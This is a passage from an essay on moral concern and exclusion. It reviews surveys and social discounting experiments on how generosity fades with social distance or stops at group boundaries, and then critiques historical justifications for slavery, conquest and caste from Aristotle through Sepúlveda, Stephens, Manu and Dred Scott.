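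Partisans also dehumanize each other. In 2020, Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans did so to about the same degree, and that each side overestimated the other's dehumanization by roughly a factor of two. A measure of universalism can easily miss this, because someone who sincerely extends his concern to "all people on all continents" may not be thinking of a neighbour who supports the other party.

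### Differences between countries

In their 36-country survey, Kirkland and colleagues found that only about 4% of the variation in moral expansiveness lay between countries. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points on the 90-point scale, so the standard deviation between countries was less than 3 points. Neither a country's wealth nor its level of democracy predicted its average score. Within countries, people who trusted others more had slightly wider moral circles, and those who perceived a bigger gap between rich and poor had slightly narrower ones. Economic conservatives scored a little lower than others, but social conservatism made no significant difference once the team controlled for economic views.

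The participants were 22 years old on average and most were at university, and these similarities may have hidden some national differences. The averages also do not show whether people in different countries exclude different beings from moral concern.

For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two other people with the same standard of living. In most questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnicity, and the other was a random stranger from the respondent's country. In the last question, the recipients were a random compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

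To interpret the answers, the team assumed that each extra dollar is worth less to someone the more he already has. Let $\alpha_G$ be the weight that a respondent gives to the closer person and $\alpha_S$ the weight that he gives to the stranger. If the value of money to each person rises with its logarithm, the best share for the closer person is

$$x_G = \frac{\alpha_G}{\alpha_G + \alpha_S}$$

Respondents gave the closer person an average share of about 63%. On this assumption, someone who gives that share weights the closer person about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger. The measure doesn't capture how much respondents care about people overall, so someone who cares equally little about everyone counts as a perfect universalist.

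The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist. A respondent's country explained only 8.4% of the variation. When Cappelen and colleagues asked half of the respondents what would be morally right, the average share for the closer person fell by 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour those close to them apparently do not think doing so is wrong.

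The survey also suggests that the American link between politics and universalism only partly holds in other countries. Across the whole sample, universalists were more supportive of reducing inequality, helping poor people abroad and accepting immigrants. But universalism was about twice as closely related to political views in rich Western countries as in other rich countries, such as Japan and South Korea, and it explained very little of people's political views in poorer countries. College graduates were more universalist than other people in the rich West but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries.

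Surveys of students and telephone owners provide little evidence about small-scale societies. In 2015, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and colleagues published a study of moral judgment in seven societies, five of them small-scale. Adults judged how bad various harmful acts were, then judged them again as if the acts had happened long ago or far away, or with an authority's approval. They tended to condemn the acts less severely in these cases. The researchers took this as evidence of moral parochialism, in which people mainly condemn wrongs that could affect their own community. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) explained that they had tested this idea against the view that moral reasoning by its nature treats violations alike wherever they occur.

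Piazza and Sousa (2016) disputed the conclusion in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*. One difficulty is that a milder rating can mean different things. Someone who rates a theft "very bad" nearby but "bad" far away has discounted it but still thinks it is wrong. They may feel just as sorry for the distant victim, but be less interested in punishing the thief or less sure of the local customs. Only people who no longer see anything wrong with the theft might have excluded the victim from moral concern, and even some of them might just be deferring to another community's rules.

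### Less weight and no weight

In the global survey, giving all the money to the closer person is the nearest thing to giving the stranger zero weight. Respondents did this in 15% of all decisions, and 6% of them did it every time. The 6% includes some people who had given everything to the stranger, because Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents, who seemed to have confused the two recipients. One reason for the reversal was that, among people who gave strangers more than half the money, those who gave more were less likely to have helped a stranger in real life.

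Even if a respondent really would give everything to his sister and nothing to a stranger, this does not show that he excludes the stranger from moral concern. Under the formula above, he would give the stranger nothing only if he gave the stranger's interests zero weight. But if he thinks a dollar is worth the same to both people however much they already have, he should give everything to his sister even if he weights her interests only 1% more heavily. He might still care enough about the stranger to jump into a river to save them.

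Most measured differences between countries, and between liberals and conservatives in their concern for other people, are therefore differences of degree. The clearest political difference over who counts at all concerns animals, plants and inanimate nature, which many people exclude from moral concern. The unborn are another case, at least for those who think an embryo has no claim that could ever be weighed against a woman's.

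Surveys like these are poorly suited to finding the exclusions that have done the most harm, because their questions cover broad categories such as foreigners or strangers. A Hungarian who splits $1,000 evenly with a random stranger from Hungary may not be picturing a Roma family, and might answer differently if the interviewer named one.

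## Does concern fade with social distance or stop at a boundary?

In the survey of 60 countries, respondents divided money between two other people, so being generous cost them nothing. Psychologists who study *social discounting*, the decline in what people will give up for others as social distance grows, ask participants to give away their own money. The amount usually shrinks gradually and never quite reaches zero, which suggests that nobody is completely outside a person's concern and that what looks like exclusion is only a steep discount. But experiments on groups suggest that generosity can also drop sharply when the recipient is outside the giver's group.

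### The social discounting task

The participant imagines a list of the 100 people closest to her, with her dearest friend or relative at number 1. In the standard instructions, quoted in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, number 100 might be someone she recognizes but cannot name. The researcher picks a number *N*, usually 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and offers her a series of choices. In one common version, she first chooses between $85 for herself and $75 for person *N*. Her own amount then drops by $10 with each choice, while person *N*'s stays at $75. If she keeps the money at $55 but gives it up at $45, the researcher takes the midpoint and records that she would forgo $50 for person *N* to receive $75.

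Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the amount people would forgo followed a hyperbola:

$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN}$$

Here $v$ is the amount forgone for person $N$, and $V$ is the amount forgone at zero distance, which is usually close to the size of the gift. The constant $k$ measures how steeply generosity falls. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Social discounting and delay discounting*, fitted a $k$ of about 0.05. The table uses that value with a $V$ of $75. For comparison, the last column shows an exponential curve that falls by the same percentage with each step down the list and matches the hyperbola at person 10.

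| Person on the list | Forgone on the hyperbola | Forgone on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 | $72.02 |
| 10 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 50 | $21.43 | $9.88 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $1.30 |

The hyperbola falls quickly among close friends and then flattens, so person 100 still gets a fair amount. It usually fits better than the exponential curve. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two curves and a straight line in a sample of 715 American adults, and the hyperbola fitted best by a wide margin.

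If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, someone on this curve gives person 100 a sixth of the weight she gives herself. She also gives person 1 nearly six times as much weight as person 100. The average respondent in the 60-country survey gave the closer person only about 1.7 times as much weight as a stranger. The two studies differed in both the recipients and the question. Many people probably think they may keep their own money but should be fairly even-handed when dividing money between others. Some of the drop in the discounting curve may therefore reflect what people think they are entitled to keep.

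### Whether the amount ever reaches zero

Neither the formula nor the exponential curve can reach zero, however large $N$ is. For the millionth person on the list, the formula still predicts that the participant would forgo about a seventh of a cent. A good fit to either curve is therefore weak evidence that concern never runs out.

Researchers also tend to fit the curve to medians or averages, which can hide people who give nothing. If the median participant would forgo $12.50 for person 100, nearly half of the participants might forgo nothing. An average can be even more misleading, because it can follow the hyperbola exactly even when nobody's concern fades. This would happen if everyone would forgo the full $75 for anyone inside a personal boundary and nothing for anyone outside it, and the share of people whose boundary includes person $N$ were always 1/(1 + 0.05$N$). Two-thirds of people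 would then include person 10, and one-sixth would include person 100.

If each participant had a sharp boundary, the median would fall straight from $75 to zero at person 20, where the share of participants still giving up money drops below half. The medians Rachlin and Jones plotted fell gradually, so sharp boundaries can't explain the behaviour of most participants, though they could still explain that of a sizeable minority.

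There are signs of such a minority. In *Social Discounting under Risk* (2017), 59 students at a Chinese university could give 130 yuan to various people. When no risk was involved, they would give up an average of 23 yuan (standard deviation 38) for the 100th person on a list ordered by closeness. The lowest possible score was just below zero, so such a wide spread suggests many students gave up little or nothing and a few gave up a great deal.

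A gift that costs the giver nothing is a better test of zero weight. *Charity Begins at Home* (Strombach, Jin and colleagues, 2013) included some choices between €75 for the participant alone and €75 each for the participant and another person. Anyone who gave the other person the slightest weight should have shared. Four of the 105 German and Chinese students never did, and the team dropped them from the analysis, so the curves leave out the participants who came closest to giving others no weight. But someone whose concern stops at a boundary would share with his sister and not with a stranger. These four refused to share with anyone, including the person they felt closest to, so they were probably selfish toward everyone or not taking the task seriously.

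Strombach and colleagues also questioned whether ranks measure social distance. A woman may feel much closer to her husband than to her best friend, but hardly distinguish between the people she ranks 90th and 91st. If so, even a steady decline in concern would look steep at the top of the list and flat at the bottom when plotted against rank. The flat tail is the main reason for thinking that concern persists a long way out, but it may come partly from using ranks. They instead had students place people on a scale of 100 icons, with a random stranger at the far end. A hyperbola still fitted well, but so did two other curves.

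### Real money and shorter tests

People might exaggerate their generosity when the money is imaginary. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, noted that few of the roughly 25 earlier experiments had used real payments. They randomly assigned 117 South African students to a version with real money or one without. They found weak evidence that students gave more when the money was real, possibly because a recipient might work out who had sent it and return the favour. Real payment also led students to name closer people at the top of their lists and more distant people at the bottom, so the two versions partly compared different recipients.

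*Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a meta-analysis, found no evidence that real and hypothetical rewards give different results. This is reassuring for small sums, but experimenters can't afford to test large ones with real money. Even Strombach and colleagues paid out only a tenth of the value of one randomly chosen decision. When Rachlin and Jones varied the size of an imaginary gift, the discount rate $k$ rose from 0.06 for $7.50 to 0.17 for $75,000. People thus become proportionally less generous to distant others as the stakes rise, and a curve based on $75 may overstate how much they would give up when the stakes are higher.

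The full social discounting task requires 63 choices. Amormino, Graue and colleagues cut these to seven in *Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). In two studies with 993 participants, scores on the short form correlated with those on the full task at 0.67 and 0.69. This is good enough for comparing groups of people, but seven choices make it hard to distinguish someone who would give a stranger a few dollars from someone who would give nothing. Both versions correlated at only 0.17 with how strongly participants said they identified with all of humanity, so stated concern for everyone only weakly predicts how someone will divide money with an acquaintance.

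### Generosity in other countries

Strombach and colleagues expected Chinese students to distinguish more sharply than Germans between their own circle and outsiders, because psychologists often describe Chinese culture as more collectivist. The rate at which generosity declined with social distance hardly differed, with a median $k$ of 0.077 in China and 0.069 in Germany. But contrary to the prediction, Chinese students gave somewhat less than Germans to the closest person and more to persons 20, 50 and 100. Germans also gave significantly less to person 2 than to person 1, while Chinese students showed no significant drop. The German drop does not simply reflect a move from family to friends, since 55% of Germans put a relative at distance 1 and 61% did so at distance 2.

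The meta-analysis likewise found no evidence that discounting depends on how individualist or collectivist a country is. It did find shallower discounting in countries with more *relational mobility*, where people can more easily form new relationships and leave old ones, but that result was barely statistically significant.

Most of this evidence comes from students. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, found that 40 of the 43 groups in comparable earlier studies were American, university students, or both. They adapted the task for 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia, and gave the same version to 40 American students. Participants ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their household, then chose between paper tickets behind a screen, knowing that one of their choices would be carried out. In Bangladesh the reward was rice,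 and a recipient could get at most 5 kilograms.

The American students showed the usual decline in sharing with social distance. Their sharing score fell by about 0.3 between the closest person and the twentieth, from roughly 0.7 for an unrelated person who was needier than themselves. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, social distance had no detectable effect once the team accounted for need and kinship. Villagers in both places gave more to people who were needier than themselves, and most cited need to explain their choices. Only 15% of the Bangladeshis mentioned relationships.

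The villagers may have treated the task as sharing out a total rather than making separate choices. All of the Indonesians, and 80% of the Bangladeshis who gave anything, switched back and forth between keeping and giving, which the standard scoring treats as inconsistent. However, inconsistent participants did not discount less than consistent ones in the two places where the team could compare them. The result also doesn't hold for all poor or rural societies. Boyer, Lienard and Xu (2012), in *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future*, found a distance effect among Turkana herders in Kenya.

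Of the 200 Bangladeshis, 160 gave nothing to anyone. They would not give up even half a kilogram of rice to give 5 kilograms to one of the people they felt closest to. Their best friends surely still mattered to them morally. In interviews, villagers told the researchers that people frown on gifts to someone who isn't in need, because such a gift is a way of claiming superiority, so some of those who gave nothing may have been showing respect.

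### Enemies and other groups

Most versions of the list exclude hostile groups. Strombach and colleagues told students to think only of people towards whom they had no negative feelings, and *Gender-Specific Effects of Cognitive Load on Social Discounting*, a later study using the same method, included the same instruction. Person 100 was a stranger whom the participant might pass in the street. The curve therefore runs from people we love to people we feel neutral about, and it would be a mistake to assume that enemies lie further along it. A person's worst enemy may be a brother or a neighbour, and in civil wars people often know their victims well.

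The discounting task can't measure hatred, either. Participants can refuse to give money but can't pay to make someone else lose it, so someone willing to pay $10 to ruin a rival would get the same score as someone who didn't care about him. People do sometimes harm others without any financial gain. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2022), in *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, gathered 93 studies of such behaviour, with 22,200 participants.

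Researchers can test whether a group boundary matters in itself by varying membership while keeping familiarity the same. The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues did this in 1971 with *minimal groups*. They told schoolboys in Bristol that they had grouped them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group, and gained nothing personally from his choices. The boys favoured their own group, and often gave it less than they could have if that put it further ahead of the other group.

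A shared label might make a stranger feel closer, in which case the boys Tajfel studied were discounting by social distance. This explanation is hard to refute if social distance means only how close someone feels. But group membership sometimes matters even when the reported distance is the same. Booysen and colleagues cite an experiment by Rachlin and Jones in which people would forgo significantly more for a relative than for a non-relative they ranked as equally close. *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* also found a premium for family among Chinese students, who treated people outside the family much as French students did.

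Concern can drop noticeably at the boundary of an everyday group. In *The Effect of Group Attachment and Social Position on Prosocial Behavior*, members of farmers' groups could share money with various recipients. On average, they gave 2.84 units to strangers, 3.07 to people from their own village (8% more than to strangers) and 4.07 to members of their own farmers' group (43% more than to strangers). Strangers still received about 70% as much as fellow members, so giving outside the group stayed well above zero.

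The step can be much larger. *Prosocial Preferences Condition Decision Effort and Ingroup Biased Generosity in Intergroup Decision-Making* reports that the odds of a generous choice were about 22 times as high when the partner belonged to the participant's own group. For example, if participants were generous to 10% of outsiders, they would be generous to about 71% of insiders.

People who generally cared more about others' payoffs showed a larger gap in how they treated the two groups. This is partly because someone who never gives can't give one group more than the other. But, as in the farm example, making people more generous doesn't necessarily make them less partial.

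### Favouring one's own group and harming another

People often favour their in-group by helping its members rather than by hurting outsiders. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann describe *parochial altruism* as the hypothesis, going back to Darwin, that "in-group love" (readiness to make sacrifices for one's own group) and "out-group hate" (readiness to attack others) evolved together. Ordinary giving experiments cannot test this, because a participant who gives everything to her own group may love its members, hate the outsiders, or both.

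In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the motive to help one's own group from the motive to hurt another. They put people into two groups and gave each person money to keep or contribute to either of two pools. Both pools benefited the contributor's group equally, but one also took money from the other group, so hurting that group cost nothing extra. Almost all contributions went to the harmless pool.

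This is evidence against hatred and some evidence against indifference. Players who gave the other group zero weight would have had no reason to prefer either pool, so about half of their contributions should have gone to the harmful one. Participants avoided it, so they apparently gave outsiders at least enough weight to break a tie. But they were in a laboratory, and their groups had no history of conflict. People at war might well choose differently.

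Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, studied harm more directly. Their 1,667 participants belonged to either minimal or political groups. Some could cut another player's bonus after that player made a fair or selfish decision. Loustau and colleagues note that people often punish outsiders more harshly than members of their own group. But punishing selfishness more harshly differs from attacking someone who has done nothing, and people may do it because they trust an outsider's intentions less.

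The Tangram Help/Hurt Task makes it easier to distinguish a refusal to help from a wish to hurt. The participant chooses puzzles for another person, who can win a prize by solving them. Easy puzzles help, difficult ones hurt, and medium ones do neither. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Validity of the Tangram Help/Hurt Task* (Kjærvik, Saleem and colleagues, 2024) found across 52 studies and 11,060 participants that scores were related to other measures of helping and hurting as expected. Someone who gives easy puzzles to her own group and medium ones to outsiders favours her group without harming anyone. If she gives the outsiders difficult ones, she is trying to make them lose. The discounting task would record both choices as a failure to give.

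### The duty to help and the duty not to harm

Every choice in the discounting task is about whether to help. When a participant keeps the money, the stranger is no worse off than before. Most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them, and that we owe it to more people, so someone who never gives money to beggars may still be appalled at the thought of robbing one.

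Suppose instead that people gave a stranger's interests the same weight when deciding whether to harm him as when deciding whether to help him. A woman who would forgo at most $12.50 to give person 100 $75 values a dollar in his hands at a sixth of a dollar in her own. She should then be willing to take $75 from him whenever she would gain more than $12.50. Few of the students who produce these curves would do that, even if they were certain nobody would find out. Either strangers count for more when the question is whether to harm them, or people treat the ban on theft as a limit on what they may do, regardless of how the gains and losses compare.

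A 2014 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues supports the first possibility. Participants could earn more money by accepting extra painful electric shocks for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Most wanted more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. In that setting they gave a stranger's pain more weight than their own, although people routinely give a stranger's income much less weight than their own. Some may have worried about guilt or about how the experimenters saw them, but these worries suggest they thought a stranger had a strong claim not to be hurt.

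In the earlier formula, the stranger can have low coverage for generosity and full coverage for protection from injury. The reverse also happens. Many American slaveholders gave their slaves Christmas presents and would have scored above zero on a task that measured gifts, even where courts, as in *State v. Mann*, gave slaves almost no protection from their masters' violence.

Helping and harming are still related. Nero and colleagues gave the discounting task to 288 people who scored very high on a test of psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness and a tendency to hurt others, and to 427 people with lower scores. The high scorers' generosity fell more steeply with social distance. They also reported more antisocial behaviour, such as aggression and rule-breaking, and the lower value they placed on other people statistically explained part of that difference. The data are correlational,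 so they do not show that caring less about others caused the behaviour.

Social discounting also seems to be linked less reliably with harming people than with helping them. *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality* replicated every earlier association it tested between discounting and helpful behaviour, but only two of four with antisocial behaviour. If someone is stingy towards strangers, we have some reason to expect them to treat strangers worse, but we can't tell from this whether they would hurt a stranger.

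A more direct test of exclusion would measure the smallest gain for which a participant would take $75 from a member of another group. A participant who gave the outsider's interests no weight would do it for a penny. One who only discounted those interests would want more, and one who hated the outsider would pay to do it.

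## Arguments that exempted slaves, castes and outsiders from universal principles

People who take what they want from another group often feel that they owe someone a justification, especially if they also profess general principles about liberty or justice. Many of their justifications have a common form:

1. Everyone who is F is owed P.
2. Group G is not F.
3. So group G is not owed P.

Some of these arguments have the form "everyone who is F is owed P; slaves are not F; so slaves are not owed P." F might be the ability to reason, or innocence, or membership in a society, and P might be liberty or a hearing in court. The argument is invalid because people who are not F may be owed P for another reason, just as actors may enter a theatre without the tickets that the audience needs. To exclude anyone, the first premise has to be that *only* those who are F are owed P, which is a much stronger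 claim. Defenders of slavery tended to argue at length that slaves were not F and to take the "only" for granted.

### Aristotle's natural slave

Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, contains an early and very influential argument of this kind. Aristotle was answering critics who said that slavery exists only by law, not by nature, and is therefore unjust. He conceded that a war may have an unjust cause and that its captives may not deserve to be slaves. But he thought other people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but can't reason for themselves, and the best they can do is use their bodies. He argued that they need a master much as a body needs a soul, so slavery is "both expedient and right" for them.

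In Aristotle's version, F is the ability to deliberate and P is freedom from a master. His second premise is that the slave "has no deliberative faculty at all", which is hard to reconcile with other things he wrote. He accepted that slaves are human, share in reason and need some virtue, and he told masters to admonish them rather than only give them orders. Later in the *Politics* he recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if slavery is good for them.

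Even if natural slaves existed, Aristotle's argument would justify enslaving only them, and he gave no reliable way to identify them. He wrote that nature would like to give slaves and free men different bodies but often fails, and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. Greeks got most of their slaves through war, piracy and trade, regardless of the captives' ability to deliberate, so by Aristotle's own standard many slaves in Athens may have been free by nature.

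The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that Aristotle was unusual among the Greeks in trying to justify slavery at all. According to a summary of his view in the Philobiblon blog post *A moral test*, Greeks of the classical period believed that their society could not function without slaves. They hoped that they and their relatives would never become slaves, and otherwise ignored the problem. Williams quotes a Greek writer who says that a slave has "the same flesh" as anyone else and that only chance has enslaved him. On this account, most Greeks did not think of slavery as either just or unjust.

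People who accept slavery as necessary don't need an argument that exempts slaves from universal principles. They can admit that slavery is a disaster for the slave and that he did nothing to deserve it. This position is more honest than Aristotle's theory, but it didn't help the slaves any more than his theory did. It also depends on the questionable belief that slavery is necessary. Greek citizens may have needed slaves to maintain their way of life, but someone who accepts slavery for that reason still puts the citizens' way of life ahead of the slaves' liberty.

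Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. He seems to have started from the need for slaves and then looked for people whose nature suited them to the role. Williams found the same pattern in Aristotle's treatment of women, who he said had a deliberative faculty "without authority". In both cases, according to Williams, society needs a division of roles and "nature provides the casting" (quoted in Philobiblon's *Women and the ancient Greeks*).

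### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

Aristotle's theory became a practical matter after Spain conquered much of the Americas. In 1550 and 1551, a council appointed by the emperor Charles V met at Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly make war on the Indians in order to rule and convert them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated the *Politics*, argued that it could. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had been a bishop in Mexico, opposed him.

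Sepúlveda had already made his case in a dialogue, excerpted in Columbia College's *The New World*. He argued that people who lack prudence are slaves by nature, and that wiser people may conquer them if they refuse to obey. The Indians, he wrote, were as inferior to the Spanish "as children to adults", and he compared the difference to that between apes and men. He cited human sacrifice, cannibalism and a lack of writing.

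The Mexicans also had cities, trade and elected kings, but Sepúlveda did not accept these as evidence of prudence, and it is hard to think of anything the Indians could have done that he would have accepted. He said that cities and trade proved only that the Indians were not bears or monkeys. He dismissed their skill in crafts because spiders make intricate things too, and he took their willing obedience to their kings as proof that they were born to serve.

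Sepúlveda accepted a principle that could have protected the Indians. He wrote that if the New World contained a civilized and humane people who worshipped the true God according to natural law, a war against them would seem to be unjust, even if they had never heard of Christ. His case for conquest therefore depended on his claims about what the Indians were like, and Las Casas disputed those claims. In a passage reprinted by Salem Press, Las Casas pointed to their kingdoms, great cities, judges and laws, and said that Sepúlveda had spoken against them out of malice or ignorance of Aristotle.

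Las Casas's written replies are available in English in Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes's *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (2023). He argued that the Indians were barbarians only in the sense that many intelligent nations had been, including the Spanish before Augustus conquered them. He asked whether Sepúlveda would have wanted the Romans to parcel out the Spanish among tyrants and work them to death in the mines. He also objected that Sepúlveda had never been to the Americas and relied for evidence on the historian Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, whom Las Casas described as one of the plunderers. Missionaries who lived among the Indians had found them quick to learn grammar, logic and music.

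Sepúlveda also argued that a delirious patient resents his doctor and an unruly boy his teacher, but both still need treatment. Las Casas replied that St Augustine had used such comparisons for heretics, whom baptism had made subject to the Church. The Indians had never been baptized, he said, so the Church had no right to punish them. He quoted St Paul: "what business is it of mine to judge those who are outside?" In this argument, being an outsider protects people, because a community can discipline only its members.

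The council never endorsed Sepúlveda's case for conquest. According to the introduction to his *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, the government banned the treatise, but Spain's wars of expansion continued in the Americas and the Philippines.

Las Casas was mostly right about the facts, but someone could accept everything he said about the Indians and still apply Aristotle's theory to another people. Las Casas himself had once proposed bringing African slaves to the Americas to spare the Indians, though he later repented. His comparison with ancient Spain is stronger in this respect because it gives the Spanish a reason to reject conquest as a way of civilizing any people, however backward they think those people are.

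### The Cornerstone speech

Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, relied even more openly on a factual premise. In *The Cornerstone Speech*, given in Savannah in March 1861, he said that Jefferson and most of the leading statesmen of his time had thought slavery violated the laws of nature. Stephens argued that they were wrong because they assumed the races were equal. He said the new government rested on the "great truth" that Black people were not equal to white people and that slavery was their natural condition.

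Stephens compared abolitionists to the insane, who he said often reason correctly from false premises. If Black people really were equal, he said, the demand for equal rights would be "logical and just". He praised a constitution under which all white people, rich or poor, were equal before the law, and he condemned earlier governments for subjugating people of their own race. If he meant what he said, he would have had to give up slavery on learning that he was wrong about race.

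He gave his audience almost no reason to think he was right. He compared his claim that the races were unequal to the discoveries of Galileo and of William Harvey, who described the circulation of the blood, because people had been slow to accept those too. The same comparison would support any unpopular claim. He also said that experience showed slavery to be best for both races, but he didn't describe that experience.

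Even real differences in ability would not have justified slavery. Jefferson, who owned slaves and had published doubts about Black people's abilities, wrote in 1809 that whatever talents they had were no measure of their rights. Isaac Newton understood more than other people, he said, but that did not make him lord of their persons or property. In a note usually dated to 1854, Abraham Lincoln told slaveholders that if superior intellect gave them the right to enslave others, the first person they met who was cleverer than they were could enslave them.

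Jefferson and Lincoln were attacking the unstated premise that only intelligent people have a right to liberty. Most people think a slow-witted white man has as much right to liberty as a clever one, so they do not believe the right depends on intelligence. A slaveholder who agreed could not consistently use intelligence to exclude anyone else. If he answered that the average intelligence of a man's race mattered instead, he would have had to explain why a person's liberty should depend on other people's intelligence.

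Most slaveholders probably never worked through an argument of this kind. In *The Problem of Culturally Normal Belief*, Siegel discusses Mr Shelby, a character in the novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* who sells two of his slaves and protests that he is only "doing what everyone does every day". People usually do well to believe what everyone around them believes, such as that the tap water is safe. But Siegel argues that when a society's belief is ill-founded, the individuals who absorb it can hold an ill-founded belief too, whether or not they deserve blame for it. She thinks the belief that people are sellable is more like a rationalization of slavery than a conclusion drawn from good evidence about the slaves.

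### The curse of Ham

Stephens said that Black people were fit for slavery "by nature, or by the curse against Canaan". The curse comes from the book of Genesis, where Ham sees his father, Noah, lying drunk and naked and tells his brothers. When Noah wakes, he curses Ham's son Canaan to be a servant of servants to his brethren. Many proslavery preachers in the American South taught that Africans were Ham's descendants and that the curse still applied to them.

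This version of the argument holds that Africans would have been owed liberty like anyone else, but lost their claim to it because they inherited the guilt of an ancestor's offence. It doesn't require them to be less intelligent or less human, and it makes them distant cousins of Europeans, since everyone in the story descends from Noah.

Critics at the time found several mistakes in the argument that Noah's curse justified slavery. The abolitionist Theodore Dwight Weld argued in *The Bible Against Slavery* (1837) that Noah had cursed only Canaan, whose descendants did not settle Africa, and that prophesying a crime does not excuse the people who commit it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote in 1845 that if the Bible allowed only Ham's descendants to be enslaved, slavery in the South would soon be unscriptural, because thousands of slaves, like him, had white fathers.

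The argument also depends on the principle that descendants may justly suffer for an ancestor's offence, which the book of Ezekiel rejects. Slaveholders did not apply this principle to themselves. Most believed that all human beings had inherited Adam's sin, but they did not conclude that this justified enslaving white people.

### Caste and duties fixed by birth

Traditional Hindu texts divide society into four classes: Brahmins (priests and scholars), Kshatriyas (warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (servants). Below all four are people whom caste Hindus have treated as untouchable. One defence of this order appeals to *karma*, the doctrine that what people do in one life affects the next. According to the *Chandogya Upanishad*, an ancient scripture, people who behave well will have a good rebirth, such as being born a Brahmin, while those who behave badly may be reborn as a dog, a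 pig or an outcaste.

Under the doctrine of karma, people suffer for their own past acts, rather than for an ancestor's as in the curse of Ham. The doctrine also applies to everyone, so a wicked Brahmin can expect a bad rebirth too. But usually the only evidence that a sweeper misbehaved in a past life is that he was born a sweeper, so using his past guilt to justify his low birth is circular. Even if he did earn his birth, it would not follow that his neighbours should make his life worse, any more than doctors should refuse to treat people injured through their own recklessness.

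The best-known attack on caste is *The Annihilation of Caste* (1936), which B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer and economist from an untouchable caste, wrote as a speech for a Hindu reform society. The society cancelled the event after seeing the text. Ambedkar answered several defences of caste that depended on factual claims. Some defenders called caste a division of labour, and he replied that it also divided the labourers, who had to do their parents' work whatever their talents. Others said that caste preserved racial purity, and he replied that a Brahmin from Punjab was of the same racial stock as the lowest castes of Punjab, and of a different stock from a Brahmin from Madras.

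Ambedkar recognized, however, that most Hindus observed caste because they were religious and their scriptures told them to, not because they were mistaken about labour or race. According to these scriptures, people's duties, and how others may treat them, depend on the class they were born into. Ambedkar cited the *Laws of Manu*, which prescribe pouring molten lead into the ears of a Shudra who listens to the Vedas, the oldest scriptures. In the epic *Ramayana*, King Rama kills a Shudra named Shambuka for overstepping his class. Ambedkar wrote that Rama should not be blamed, since a king who upholds such an order has a duty to punish those who break it.

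Someone who accepts this morality never believed in a universal right to learning, so he has not made an exception to one. He would not have to change his mind if he discovered that Shudras are as clever as Brahmins. By contrast, Stephens said he would have had to accept the abolitionists' conclusion if their view of race had been correct.

The *Laws of Manu* lists some duties common to all four classes, such as not injuring others and not stealing, which a reformer could try to build on. But it sets out the separate duties of each class at far greater length, and its penalties depend heavily on the class of the offender and of the victim.

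Ambedkar therefore had to argue for a new principle. He conceded that people are unequal, and that equality "may be a fiction", but asked whether we should treat them as unequal because they are. He argued that people do not earn their heredity or upbringing, so a competition between a rich man's son and a sweeper's son selects the privileged rather than the able. A statesman also has neither the time nor the knowledge to sort millions of people by what each deserves, so he has to treat them alike. Ambedkar thought that to persuade Hindus of this, reformers would have to destroy the belief that the scriptures were sacred.

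Mohandas Gandhi replied in his newspaper that untouchability was wrong, but that the true law of the four classes only taught people to earn their living by their ancestral calling. He held that a scavenger's work had the same merit before God as a Brahmin's. Columbia University's *About the "Annihilation of Caste" Multimedia Study Environment* notes that Ambedkar printed the exchange in his appendices. Ambedkar observed there that Gandhi came from a caste of traders but had become a lawyer, then a politician and a kind of saint, without ever going into trade. Gandhi did accept a universal principle, that all callings deserve equal respect, but his own career suggests that respect was a poor substitute for the freedom to choose another calling.

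### Who "all men" were

People have also excluded a group from a principle by arguing that those who stated it never meant to include that group. Chief Justice Roger Taney used this argument in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued in federal court for his own freedom and his family's. Taney held that no descendant of African slaves, even a free one, could be a citizen with the right to bring such a suit.

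The Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal was an obstacle for Taney. He admitted that the words "would seem to embrace the whole human family", and that people in 1857 would understand them that way. But many of the men who adopted them held slaves, and Taney argued that if they had meant to include Africans, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles. He thought them too honourable for that, so he concluded that they could not have meant to include Africans.

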